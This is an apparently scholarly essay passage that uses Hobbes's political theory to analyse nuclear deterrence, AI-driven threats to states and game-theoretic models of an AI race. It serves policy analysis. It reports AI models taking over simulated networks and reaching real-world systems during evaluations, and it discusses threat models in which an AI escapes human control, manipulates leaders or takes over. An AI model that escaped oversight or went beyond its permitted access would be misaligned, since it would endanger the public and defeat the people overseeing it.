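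Wendt also has to explain why anyone would build a world state, since its usefulness does not guarantee that they will. He argues that states, like individuals, struggle for recognition from one another, and that this struggle leads them to form a shared identity and eventually a common state. Technology pushes them in this direction by making war more destructive and larger states possible to organize. Wendt concludes that a world state is inevitable. Its members would expect to settle conflicts peacefully and would protect one another from attack, and a common authority would make binding decisions.

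National identity could also work against this process. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) treats states' need for a stable identity as an obstacle to escaping the nuclear danger, though one that changes in national identity could help remove. Deudney himself now rejects a world state as impractical and prefers an order in which powers restrain one another.

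### Kavka's version of the argument

The philosopher Gregory Kavka gave the general line of reasoning a name, the Nuclear World Government Argument, in *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987). It claims that states with nuclear weapons need a world government for the same reasons that Hobbes's individuals need a sovereign, which Kavka sums up as safety from one another and the benefits of cooperation. The argument has four premises:

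1. Without a common power, nuclear-armed states cannot be safe from one another.
2. Without a common power, they cannot enjoy the benefits of cooperation.
3. A world government would provide both.
4. Nothing less would provide both.

The premise about cooperation looks false as it stands. States have traded throughout the nuclear age, and even the superpowers reached agreements on arms control. They might have cooperated more under a world government, but that is a much weaker claim than the one Hobbes made about individuals.

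Lloyd gives reasons to doubt the premise that a world government would make states safe. Hobbes worried a great deal about factions, and differences of language, religion and history would produce many of them in a world state. Laws are hard to enforce over long distances, which makes rebellion more tempting. People also have some interests they would die for, such as their children's welfare or their religious duties, and threats of force cannot stop people who are willing to die. A world government that tried to impose common norms might therefore face rebellions it could not easily put down. If the rebels captured nuclear weapons, a civil war could be as destructive as the international war the government was supposed to prevent.

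Kavka (1987), in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, considers world government, unilateral disarmament, strategic defense and mutual disarmament as alternatives to deterrence. He rejected world government as unrealistic and thought the Soviet threat ruled out disarming alone. In the long run he favored mutual disarmament, and he considered deterrence morally permissible if both sides were sincerely working toward that goal. His position implies that something less than a world government could suffice, but it does not show that states would be wrong to submit to one if they could. According to Naticchia, Kavka thought that Hobbes had basically ignored international relations but that his theory could in principle cover them.

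Nuclear weapons also make a world sovereign harder to create, because they give even fairly weak states a way to refuse. Craig argues in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2019) that illiberal nuclear powers would reject a *Pax Americana*, a peace dominated by the United States, and that such an order would therefore fail to solve the nuclear problem. Hobbes's sovereign can frighten every subject into obeying because no subject can match its power. A world government would have to disarm any state able to destroy its capital before it could frighten that state into obeying.

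### What deterrence has and has not shown

Bull observed in 1981 that nuclear weapons had not driven states toward a world government. Many people instead saw the increased danger as a new guarantee of peace. The fear of death, which in Hobbes's theory leads individuals to submit to a sovereign, had kept the nuclear powers armed against one another, in what he called the "posture of gladiators," but had also made them more careful. Bull described the superpowers' understandings on arms control, crises and spheres of influence as examples of "articles of peace," Hobbes's other name for his laws of nature.

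An example with invented numbers shows why fear had this effect. Suppose an uneasy peace is worth 2 to each of two nuclear states, being destroyed is worth −10, and destroying the other and surviving is worth 1. Neither wants a war. If whoever strikes first can wipe out all the other's weapons, a state that expects an attack with probability *q* gets 2(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 2 − 12*q*, by waiting, and 1 by striking. Striking is better when *q* is above one twelfth, or about 8%. This is Hobbes's trap again, with an even lower threshold than Ruth and Owen faced.

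Now suppose that each state has missiles on hidden submarines, which would survive an attack and destroy the attacker. Striking first is then worth −10, and waiting is better unless the other side is certain to attack. Unlike a person killed in their sleep, a state can retaliate even after it is destroyed, because its submarine crews survive. Strategists call this a *second-strike capability*. It is a modern case of Spinoza's point that a state's defenses do not depend on any one member.

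Nuclear weapons may therefore have made the strongest states almost as vulnerable as individuals without giving them the same reason to attack first, and Hobbes's argument depends on both conditions. States also still lack the equality Hobbes saw among individuals, since most have no nuclear weapons, and Bull noted that the spread of these weapons had not eliminated differences in vulnerability.

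*Kenneth Waltz's Thermonuclear Dilemma* explains that Waltz, an international relations theorist, believed that second-strike arsenals were the main cause of peace among the great powers, and that the world would have a promising future with more nuclear states. Nuclear war leaves leaders unsure whether they will survive, not just whether they will win, as in a conventional war. Diskaya, who wrote the paper, finds this optimism surprising, given that Waltz had argued in *Man, the State, and War* (1959) that wars occur because nothing exists to prevent them. If Waltz was right about deterrence, it does part of what a sovereign would do to keep the peace, even though states have no sovereign above them.

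The nuclear powers pass Hobbes's own test, since their people have continued to farm, build and trade under the threat of destruction, often becoming much richer. The test may be too easy, though. Farmers will not plant if they expect robbers this season, but they will plant as usual if they think there is a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, even though they may have good reason to want that chance removed.

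The absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so rival states have had nuclear weapons for 77 years without using them on one another. Under the simplifying assumption that every year carries the same independent risk *r* of nuclear war, the chance of getting through 77 years without one is (1 − *r*)⁷⁷.

| Annual risk | Chance of 77 years without nuclear war | Chance of at least one nuclear war in the next 100 years |
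|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 2% | 21% | 87% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

The 77 years without war are good evidence against an annual risk of 5%, since going that long without one would then have been very unlikely. They do little to distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%, because they are only about twice as likely at the lower figure. Yet the two figures imply very different prospects for the next century. The evidence is weaker still if a war would have killed nearly everyone, because few people would then be left to notice that deterrence had failed.

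We also can't tell from the record why the peace lasted. Deterrence may have been the main reason, but memories of the Second World War, trade and luck may have helped. Hobbes defined war so broadly that he would not have called this period peace.

Nuclear deterrence requires that a state can tell who attacked it, that enough of its forces survive to retaliate, and that the attacker fears retaliation. If advanced AI removed any of these conditions, decades of restraint with nuclear weapons would be a poor guide to what states would do.

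## What advanced AI changes about the vulnerability of states

Advanced AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. It could help attackers who are hard to identify or who don't care about retaliation. It could also help one state destroy another's nuclear weapons before they can be launched. And an AI that had escaped human control would have no cities to threaten with retaliation.

AI would bring states closer to the natural equality of Hobbes's individuals if it let weak states and small groups badly hurt strong ones. It would move them further from that equality if it made one state invulnerable to everyone else.

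It also matters who is vulnerable, because a state, its rulers and its population can be destroyed separately, while an individual has only one life. A coup removes the rulers and leaves the state in place. Conquest can end a state while most of its people live, and a pandemic can kill millions without bringing down a government.

### Stronger weapons for the weak

In Hobbes's account, the weak can kill the strong through stealth or numbers. AI could give hackers both, because a small group could run many copies of a system that works like a skilled attacker. The best recent evidence that such systems exist is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a report by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body.

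Zero Energy is a simulated company network on which AISI measures whether AI models can carry out an attack without human help. AISI had built a weak path into its earlier networks for the models to find. This time it spent five months building a network with no deliberate way in, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI then tested three of OpenAI's models:

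| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. Progress has been fast. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a much easier test, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts.

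AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. This matters little if the attacker is a government that controls the model, since it could switch the safeguards off too. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that there was also no security team watching the network, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The lack of a security team is a more important limit than the missing safeguards, because a real intruder has to avoid being noticed for hours.

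In another outside test, some targets were still too hard for the models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite."

So far these models strengthen states that are already powerful, since an American company built them and decides who can use them. They would make states more equal only if the same hacking ability became cheap and widespread. In its 2025 evaluations, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models. The gap has since narrowed, although AISI cautions that open models may not match the most recent jumps in ability. If they keep up, anyone with suitable hardware could have roughly the hacking ability of GPT-6.2 Astra before the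 end of 2027.

Attackers already use weaker AI tools. The NCSC has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, partly because hackers can combine ready-made attack software with cheap open models, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of these tools, Artex, which was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October. But the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses and were easy to detect, and the NCSC thinks ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all of them.

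Breaking into a network also falls far short of destroying a state. In 2015, hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, and the grid recovered. The head of the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026). Such attacks could kill people who depend on hospitals or heating, but a government would normally survive them. They may do more harm to deterrence, because a state that cannot identify its attacker does not know whom to punish.

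Biological weapons fit Hobbes's premise better, since a small group could in principle kill millions of people with an infectious pathogen. The evidence here is less direct, partly because nobody can safely test a whole attack. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) notes that scientists have recently used AI to produce novel viruses, but those scientists were experts. In the 2025 Active Site study, AI gave novices little help with laboratory work. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the transcripts and finds that the models frequently gave wrong advice. The novices' inexperience was therefore not the only obstacle, and newer models give more accurate advice, so the 2025 result may no longer hold.

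How much this adds to the danger is uncertain. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic lab skills. But *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) finds that tests of AI models' biological knowledge are a long way from estimating real-world risk. The political scientist James Fearon points out that after making a dangerous agent, an attacker must still produce and spread it on a large scale, which is difficult and easier to detect. A pathogen that spreads by itself would remove much of that difficulty.

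In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that the spread of such weapons to individuals and small groups is likely to be AI's most worrying effect on national security. He writes that if AI let everyone on Earth make a deadly and infectious pathogen, more than one of the 8 billion would try.

That would endanger populations much more than states or rulers. It still supports the premise about exposure if only individuals matter, as Sætra argues. But it does not directly justify a world sovereign. Terrorists would not be parties to an agreement among states, and most already live under a government whose job is to stop them. Hobbes's first remedy would be to make that government more effective. The reason to go further is that a pathogen made in a badly governed country can kill people everywhere.

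Even then, the strongest states might be able to manage the danger together. Fearon compares this danger to the spread of nuclear weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union both came to see as a threat. He expects AI to be much harder to control, because the capabilities that help a terrorist also have enormous benefits.

Nuclear weapons have been an equalizer for weak states for some time. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the US population, but Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. This equality has not led either country to seek a common ruler.

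### A leader beyond reach

AI could also make states much less equal. After an intelligence explosion, one state might quickly get far ahead of the rest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways analysts fear the leading state could neutralize a rival's nuclear deterrent. It might find and destroy the rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or it might build a missile defense that nothing gets through.

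Fearon thinks both are unlikely, even with superintelligence. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them together under real conditions. Suppose an attacker has to destroy 200 targets and each attack works 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. For a 99% chance of destroying them all, each attack could fail only about once in 20,000 attempts.

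But failures may not be independent, because a flaw in a shared communications system could disable many weapons at once. The Astra models were good at finding such flaws in AISI's test. Fearon proposes isolating nuclear command systems more rigorously from outside networks and protecting messages with random codes printed on paper. He adds that a cyberattack would probably disable the weapons only for a time, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government. Isolation doesn't guarantee protection, since the Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at an Iranian plant that had no internet connection. Still, nuclear command systems are a much harder target than a simulated company network.

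The defender has many other countermeasures, most of which do not require advanced AI:

- Decoys multiply the number of targets an attacker has to check.
- A general who picks a plan by tossing a coin in private is unpredictable, even to a superintelligence.
- Missile submarines could hide in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, if the oceans became transparent.
- A state that could not get missiles through a rival's defenses could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

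Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders. Hidden submarines don't help if the AI controls the people who command them, so a threat to the leaders could endanger the whole state.

His argument also depends on states having countermeasures in place before they need them, and a submarine takes years to build. The attacker would face delays as well, since it would have to turn its AI's ideas into working sensors and weapons. But if its AI could also speed up manufacturing, the defender might fall behind before it could respond.

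The danger can grow even when a first strike might fail. In the earlier example of two nuclear states, peace is worth 2, a successful first strike 1 and being destroyed −10. Let *d* be the chance that a first strike disarms the other side, and suppose a state whose strike fails is destroyed. Striking is then worth *d* − 10(1 − *d*), or 11*d* − 10. Waiting is still worth 2 − 12*q*, where *q* is the expected chance of attack, so striking is better when *q* is above 1 − 11*d*/12.

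| Chance that a first strike disarms the other side | Expected chance of attack above which striking is better |
|---|---|
| 0% | never |
| 50% | 54% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 100% | 8% |

At 90%, a first strike is still a terrible gamble in calm times, but a leader might take it in a crisis. That decision depends on what leaders believe about *d*, and they may be wrong. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack. Fearon thinks a planned attack outside a crisis is unlikely, but he also sees a risk in a crisis where each side fears that the other will strike first.

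AI gives nuclear states a Hobbesian reason to submit to a common ruler only if both sides fear a disarming strike. If countermeasures work, the states remain vulnerable to one another but can still rely on deterrence. If only one side could disarm the other, that side would have little to fear.

In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that people set up sovereigns by consent because nobody could rule the rest by force. If there had been a man of "power irresistible," he writes, that man would have had no reason not to rule and defend everyone as he saw fit. Hobbes uses the point to explain God's right to rule, but it applies equally to a state that expects to become invulnerable through AI. By Hobbes's reasoning, such a state has no reason to submit to a global sovereign and does no wrong if it takes control.

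A leader would have to be very confident to reason this way, because a state that is ahead today may not win. While the outcome is uncertain, even the leading state has some reason to accept a common authority as insurance, though that reason weakens as its lead grows.

States that are behind have more reason to submit, but they cannot create a world sovereign without the leader, because an authority that only they obeyed would be too weak to frighten the leader. They could accept the leader's protection or rely on nuclear weapons if they have any. They could also try to sabotage the leader's AI projects, at the risk of a preventive war. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attempt sabotage, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

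Countries without nuclear weapons are the most exposed, and Fearon's argument gives them little reason to feel safe. He notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and AI could give other attackers a similar advantage. Non-nuclear countries therefore have the strongest reason to want a world sovereign, though they are the least able to create one.

A state's lead over its rivals would not protect its own rulers and people either, because its constitution could collapse even as the state became unbeatable abroad. Fearon cites work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on AI-enabled coups, in which a few officials, officers or heads of AI projects seize power with an AI workforce loyal only to them.

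### An AI that nobody controls

A lead over rivals does not protect a state from losing control of its own AI. Rendall and colleagues treat this as a separate risk from being overtaken by a rival or going to war with one. They point out that a state with superintelligence could replace international anarchy with a hierarchy, but an AI that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch." Such an AI could end every government while leaving people alive, or kill everyone. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act as agents in their own right, so his defense of nuclear deterrence does not cover this danger.

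There is some evidence that developers cannot always contain their systems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. These incidents are weak evidence that an AI would try to escape for its own purposes, but they show that a test can affect systems outside it.

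An escaped AI would be a hazard shared by all states, rather than a threat that states pose to one another. Suppose Ruth and Owen have neighboring farms, trust each other completely, and own no guns. In a dry summer, Ruth burns brush, and each fire has a small chance of spreading and destroying both farms. Owen wants her to stop, but he has no reason to fear an attack from her. Conquering Owen would not make Ruth any safer if she went on burning brush.

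Hobbes's argument from distrust does not fit the case of an AI escaping control, because nobody in that case is arming out of fear of anybody else. States might unite against an AI that had already escaped, but by then it could be too late. Before the escape, they have no enemy to unite against, because the AI projects are ones that states and companies run for their own benefit.

The common hazard calls for an argument from public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped to provide them, and which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Protection from an escaped AI is an example. Suppose a state expects to gain 10 from an AI project with a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The disaster would do 2,000 of harm to the world, including 200 to the state itself. The state's expected loss is only 2, so it would go ahead even if it had no rivals, although the world's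 expected loss is 20.

This kind of safety also depends heavily on the least careful developer. If ten projects each have an independent 1% chance per year of letting a dangerous AI escape, the total risk is almost 10% per year. If nine of them cut their risk to 0.1% but the tenth lets its own rise to 10%, the total still rises to about 11%.

There is a good case for rules that bind every developer, but such rules require much less than Hobbes's sovereign. Owen needs a say over Ruth's fires, and perhaps the right to inspect her land in dry weather, but not a ruler who also decides what she may own, teach and publish. States have dealt with some shared hazards without any ruler above them. They eradicated smallpox by 1980, with the United States and the Soviet Union both donating vaccine, even though the virus could have survived in any country that failed to act. Smallpox was an easier case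 because no country profited from keeping it, whereas a state that gives up a dangerous AI project may lose a great deal of money and power.

Agreement without a government is also harder when there are more parties. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, the philosopher David Hume observed that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people cannot, because each will try to leave the work to the rest, and Hume thought this was one reason to have governments. Only a few states can currently build the most advanced AI, so they are closer to the two neighbors. If it becomes cheap enough for many others to build, agreement will be harder and the case for a common authority will be stronger.

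Rivalry can also make Hobbes's argument relevant again. A state may be willing to stop a dangerous project but continue because it fears that a rival will. A power able to restrain both could remove that fear, and with it the state's reason to continue. Removing the fear would not be enough to stop a state that wants the project for its own sake.

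## Whether only a sovereign can end an AI race

Hobbes's claim that agreements need an enforcer is much more convincing if states want to race regardless of what their rivals do than if they race only out of fear. Hobbes scholars have argued for decades about which of these motives drives his state of nature, and researchers now have a similar argument about AI.

### Models of Hobbes's state of nature

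John Rawls called Hobbes's state of nature the "classical example" of a prisoner's dilemma, and Gauthier compared it to the problem of disarmament among modern states. On this reading, people need someone to punish attackers. *Unravelling into war* (Schaefer and Sohn, 2021) objects that this reading leaves out fear. Someone in a prisoner's dilemma would attack even a neighbor they knew to be peaceful, whereas many of Hobbes's people would leave such a neighbor alone.

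Kavka preferred a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which people meet again and can later punish anyone who cheats. The threat of punishment doesn't help if both sides know which meeting will be the last. Neither has anything to lose by cheating at that meeting, so neither has a reason to cooperate at the one before, and so on back to the first. If nobody knows when the meetings will end, patient people can keep the peace by refusing to cooperate with cheaters.

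That result is awkward for Hobbes, because such people could do without an absolute sovereign. The philosopher Jean Hampton suggested that some people are too short-sighted to see the benefits of cooperating. Schaefer and Sohn reply that on this account fools cause war, whereas Hobbes thought sensible people also attack when they are unsure whom they face. They add that the repeated game allows both war and peace, so it can't predict which will occur.

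Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, points out that Hobbes has separate laws of nature for giving up the right to everything when others do and for keeping agreements. Moehler concludes that people in the state of nature lack only assurance about one another, and that the temptation to cheat becomes a problem after they have founded a society. With his payoffs, a person should cooperate only if they are at least two-thirds sure that the other will, as Ruth had to be about Owen.

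Schaefer and Sohn agree that trust is the main problem, but they think the assurance game makes it too easy to solve. In that game, two people who both want peace could cooperate after talking, or after one of them made the first move. The game also leaves out people who enjoy conquest. In their own model, people differ in how much they care about having more than others, and nobody knows how much anyone else cares. That uncertainty is enough to make trust unravel until everyone is at war.

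Vanderschraaf (2006) reaches a less bleak result in *War or Peace?*, where people learn from experience. They may settle into peace or war depending on where they start, but even a small percentage of "dominators," who exploit anyone who cooperates, can cause a general war.

Suppose, for example, that 5 people out of 100 always attack. Another 15 attack once the chance of meeting an attacker is above 4%, 30 more once it is above 15%, and the other 50 once it is above 40%. The first 5 provoke the 15, which makes 20 attackers. Those 20 provoke the 30, which makes 50, and then everyone attacks. If there had been only 3 attackers at the start, nobody else would have joined them. An AI race has far fewer participants, but a single government that wants supremacy for its own sake could have the same effect on rivals who can't tell which government it is.

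In *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, Eggers (2011) argues that no single game fits the whole state of nature. Some of its conflicts are over things people can't share, so no peaceful compromise is possible. Supremacy through AI is one of these things, since only one state can have it, but an agreement can give every state safety from AI.

### Hobbes's answer to the Foole

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes replies to a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever breaking it benefits him. The Foole's strongest example is a betrayal that makes the traitor so powerful that he can ignore what anyone else can do.

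Hobbes defends keeping a covenant only where the other side has already done its part, or where some power will make it do so. Suppose Ruth and Owen promise each other to hand over their guns, and Ruth has handed over hers. Hobbes argues that Owen should now do the same, because nobody can survive a state of war without allies, and allies will not knowingly keep a man who thinks it reasonable to betray them. Owen might get away with breaking his promise if they fail to notice, but he can't count on their mistakes. Since breaking it would be likely to destroy him, it would be unreasonable even if he got lucky. Hobbes argues similarly against seizing a throne by treachery, because the usurper can't reasonably expect to succeed and would teach others to try the same.

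This is a good argument against breaking most agreements about AI. A state that cheats may lose allies, trade and access to computer chips. But the argument assumes that the cheater will still need others, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage might not. Such a state would be the strongest example for the Foole's view. Hobbes could still reply that a cheater can't count on gaining that advantage, and the risk of losing control of its own AI strengthens his reply. Whether cheating is reasonable then depends on how large the risks and the possible gain are.

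### An invented race

Suppose two evenly matched states can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. A state gains 10 by being first and loses 20 by being left behind, and each state loses 100 in a catastrophe. If both hold back, each gets 0.

If one state races alone, it takes some care, and the risk of catastrophe is 5%. This risk is an expected loss of 5 for each state, so the racer gets 10 − 5 = 5 and the other gets −20 − 5 = −25. If both race, they hurry, and the risk is 15%. Each has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is half the prize, minus half the loss from being left behind, minus 15 for the risk, or 5 − 10 − 15 = −20.

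| | Risk of 5% with one racer, 15% with two | Risk of 15% with one racer, 25% with two |
|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 0 each | 0 each |
| **Only one races** | racer 5, other −25 | racer −5, other −35 |
| **Both race** | −20 each | −30 each |

With the lower risks, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A state does better by racing if its rival holds back (5 instead of 0) and also if its rival races (−20 instead of −25). Both therefore race, and both end up much worse off than if both had held back.

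With the higher risks, the race is an assurance game. Racing against a rival that holds back now brings −5, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back prefers to do the same. If the rival races, racing is still better (−30 instead of −35). With these numbers, a state should hold back if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will.

The change comes when the risk from a single racer passes 10%, the point at which the expected loss from catastrophe equals the prize. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, derives nearly the same rule. If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the risk is above 10%, and the threshold falls to 1% if catastrophe is 99 times as bad. But the weights are open to dispute. A commenter on the post notes that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure aging might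 value winning very highly.

The post also points out that the size of the loss from being left behind doesn't affect the point at which an assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because a state whose rival is holding back is in no danger of being left behind. But a larger loss does mean that the state needs more trust in its rival, which can make the race almost as hard to stop as a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is 100 instead of 20, a state in the higher-risk version should hold back only if it is more than 90% sure its rival will too.

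The two states may also disagree about the risk, with one believing the lower figures and the other the higher ones. The less worried state will then race whatever happens. The more worried state would hold back if it could trust its rival, but it knows it can't, so it races too. Convincing one government of the danger is therefore not enough to stop the race.

A sovereign could stop them without convincing anybody. In both versions, a penalty of more than 5 for racing makes holding back the better choice, whatever the rival does. Other states could impose the same penalty through sanctions, without a sovereign. But a state would ignore the threat of a penalty if it expected to win the race and then be too strong to punish.

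### Recent models of the real race

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing are actually reasons to hold back. Those who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and draw three conclusions:

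- Rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was finished.
- An AI able to defeat every army would be extremely dangerous if it escaped control, and the very fast progress needed to create such a lead would make it harder to control.
- The few people in charge of the AI would gain the same advantage over their own country, which could end its democracy.

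States would therefore rather have mutual restraint than win a race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0, which seem to stand for mutual restraint, racing alone, a race by both and being left behind. On that reading, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. They conclude that a treaty would need little enforcement.

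This conclusion depends heavily on what governments want. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek only security, which leaves out the dominators who cause so much trouble in Hobbes's account. The danger to democracy also won't deter a ruler who has already abolished it, or an official who expects to be one of the few people in charge. Their case is strongest against the claim that the United States must race purely to defend itself.

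Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, leave open which game describes the race between states. Their report for RAND, an American research organization, models two identical countries that can develop AGI at a normal speed or accelerate by taking less care. One country is certain to win and gets *A*, while the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance *x* of winning that is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

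Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, for an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is larger than *c*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the race is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

For example, let *A* be 100, *B* 20 and *x* 0.25. The gain from accelerating is then 0.25 × 80 = 20. If *c* is 10, both countries accelerate. If *c* is 25, both would prefer to be careful together, but each has to be more than 80% sure that the other will be careful. This required confidence is the gain divided by *c*, so it falls to 20% if *c* is 100. A country that sees the danger as only slightly greater than the gain therefore needs a lot of trust in the other country to be careful.

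Abraham and colleagues also study a race over many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round. Each country can threaten to accelerate forever if the other accelerates once. Suppose the gain is 20 and *c* is 10, which would be a prisoner's dilemma in a single round, and ignore any profits made along the way. A country that cheats gains its advantage only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but it suffers the harm of a dangerous race either way. Cheating is therefore a bad idea if the chance that AGI arrives in the round in which it cheats is below 50%. This is much like Hobbes's answer to the Foole. However, the threat deters less as AGI gets closer, which is when states most need it to work.

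*Are We Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, two states each choose once between pausing and racing, and there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced. A safe win is worth 1, and catastrophe is a loss of *C*. The model also includes the size of one state's lead, the winner's advantage *W* (1 means the winner takes everything), and technological uncertainty *σ*, which makes the result of the race harder to predict.

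The appendix gives formulas for when each state should pause. For two evenly matched states, they produce these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

In the case with the highest thresholds, both states race if *C*, the ratio of how bad a catastrophe is to how good a safe win is, is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, so a treaty would hardly be necessary. A government that takes human extinction seriously would probably put *C* well above 8.9. More uncertainty lowers the thresholds because taking risks does less to improve a state's chance of winning.

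The incentives change when one state is ahead. If its lead gives it an 88% chance of winning when both behave alike, with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, the same formulas imply that it should pause whatever its rival does once *C* is above about 1.4. The state behind should race against a paused leader until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between these values, the leader pauses and its rival races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion." Trust doesn't solve this problem, because the leader would be right to distrust its rival.

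Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, because people increasingly see the danger. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration signed by 28 countries, and the new government institutes for AI safety. This is good evidence that concern has spread, but a government can sign a declaration about catastrophic risk and still want to win the race. They acknowledge that leaders also have their own contests, such as the next election, and that more than two states may eventually be able to compete.

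In all three models, restraint is rational when states see enough danger in racing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that existential risks that accumulate could create conditions for cooperation. This undermines the Hobbesian premise that agreements always fail without an enforcer. But the models of Abraham and Roussel and their colleagues assume that both states view the danger the same way, and Katzke and Futerman assume that both are well informed. If states disagree about the risk or hide what they want, an agreement is harder to reach than these models suggest.

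### What verification can and cannot supply

Inspections are most useful in an assurance game, where a state's only reason to race is that its rival might. Katzke and Futerman note that verification lets each side see what the other is doing without changing the payoffs. It can be imperfect, because in the higher-risk version of the invented race it only has to make each state more than 50% sure that the other will hold back.

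Inspections can also help in a prisoner's dilemma if the inspected state expects its rival to respond. In the lower-risk version, suppose inspectors have a chance *d* of catching a cheater early enough for its rival to join the race on equal terms. Cheating brings −20 if the inspectors catch it in time and 5 if they don't, or 5 − 25*d* on average. Holding back brings 0, so cheating is worse than holding back if *d* is above 20%. The rival's threat to respond is believable because a state does better by racing if the other state is racing.

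However, inspectors have to find a cheater's project quickly. If an intelligence explosion could give the cheater an insurmountable lead within weeks, finding the project after two months would be useless. Hobbes's sovereign would face the same deadline, but it could shut the project down, while a rival that can only join the race might be too late to catch up.

Inspections also reveal secrets. According to the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, arms control is rare because monitoring has to show that a state is complying without exposing it to attack. In later work, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that control is easiest when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian ones, and when armies and economies don't already depend on it. General-purpose AI fits both conditions poorly. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to monitor,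 because it would need huge data centers that other states could spot without sending inspectors. They admit that this would change if developers could spread the work over many sites or do it with much less computing power.

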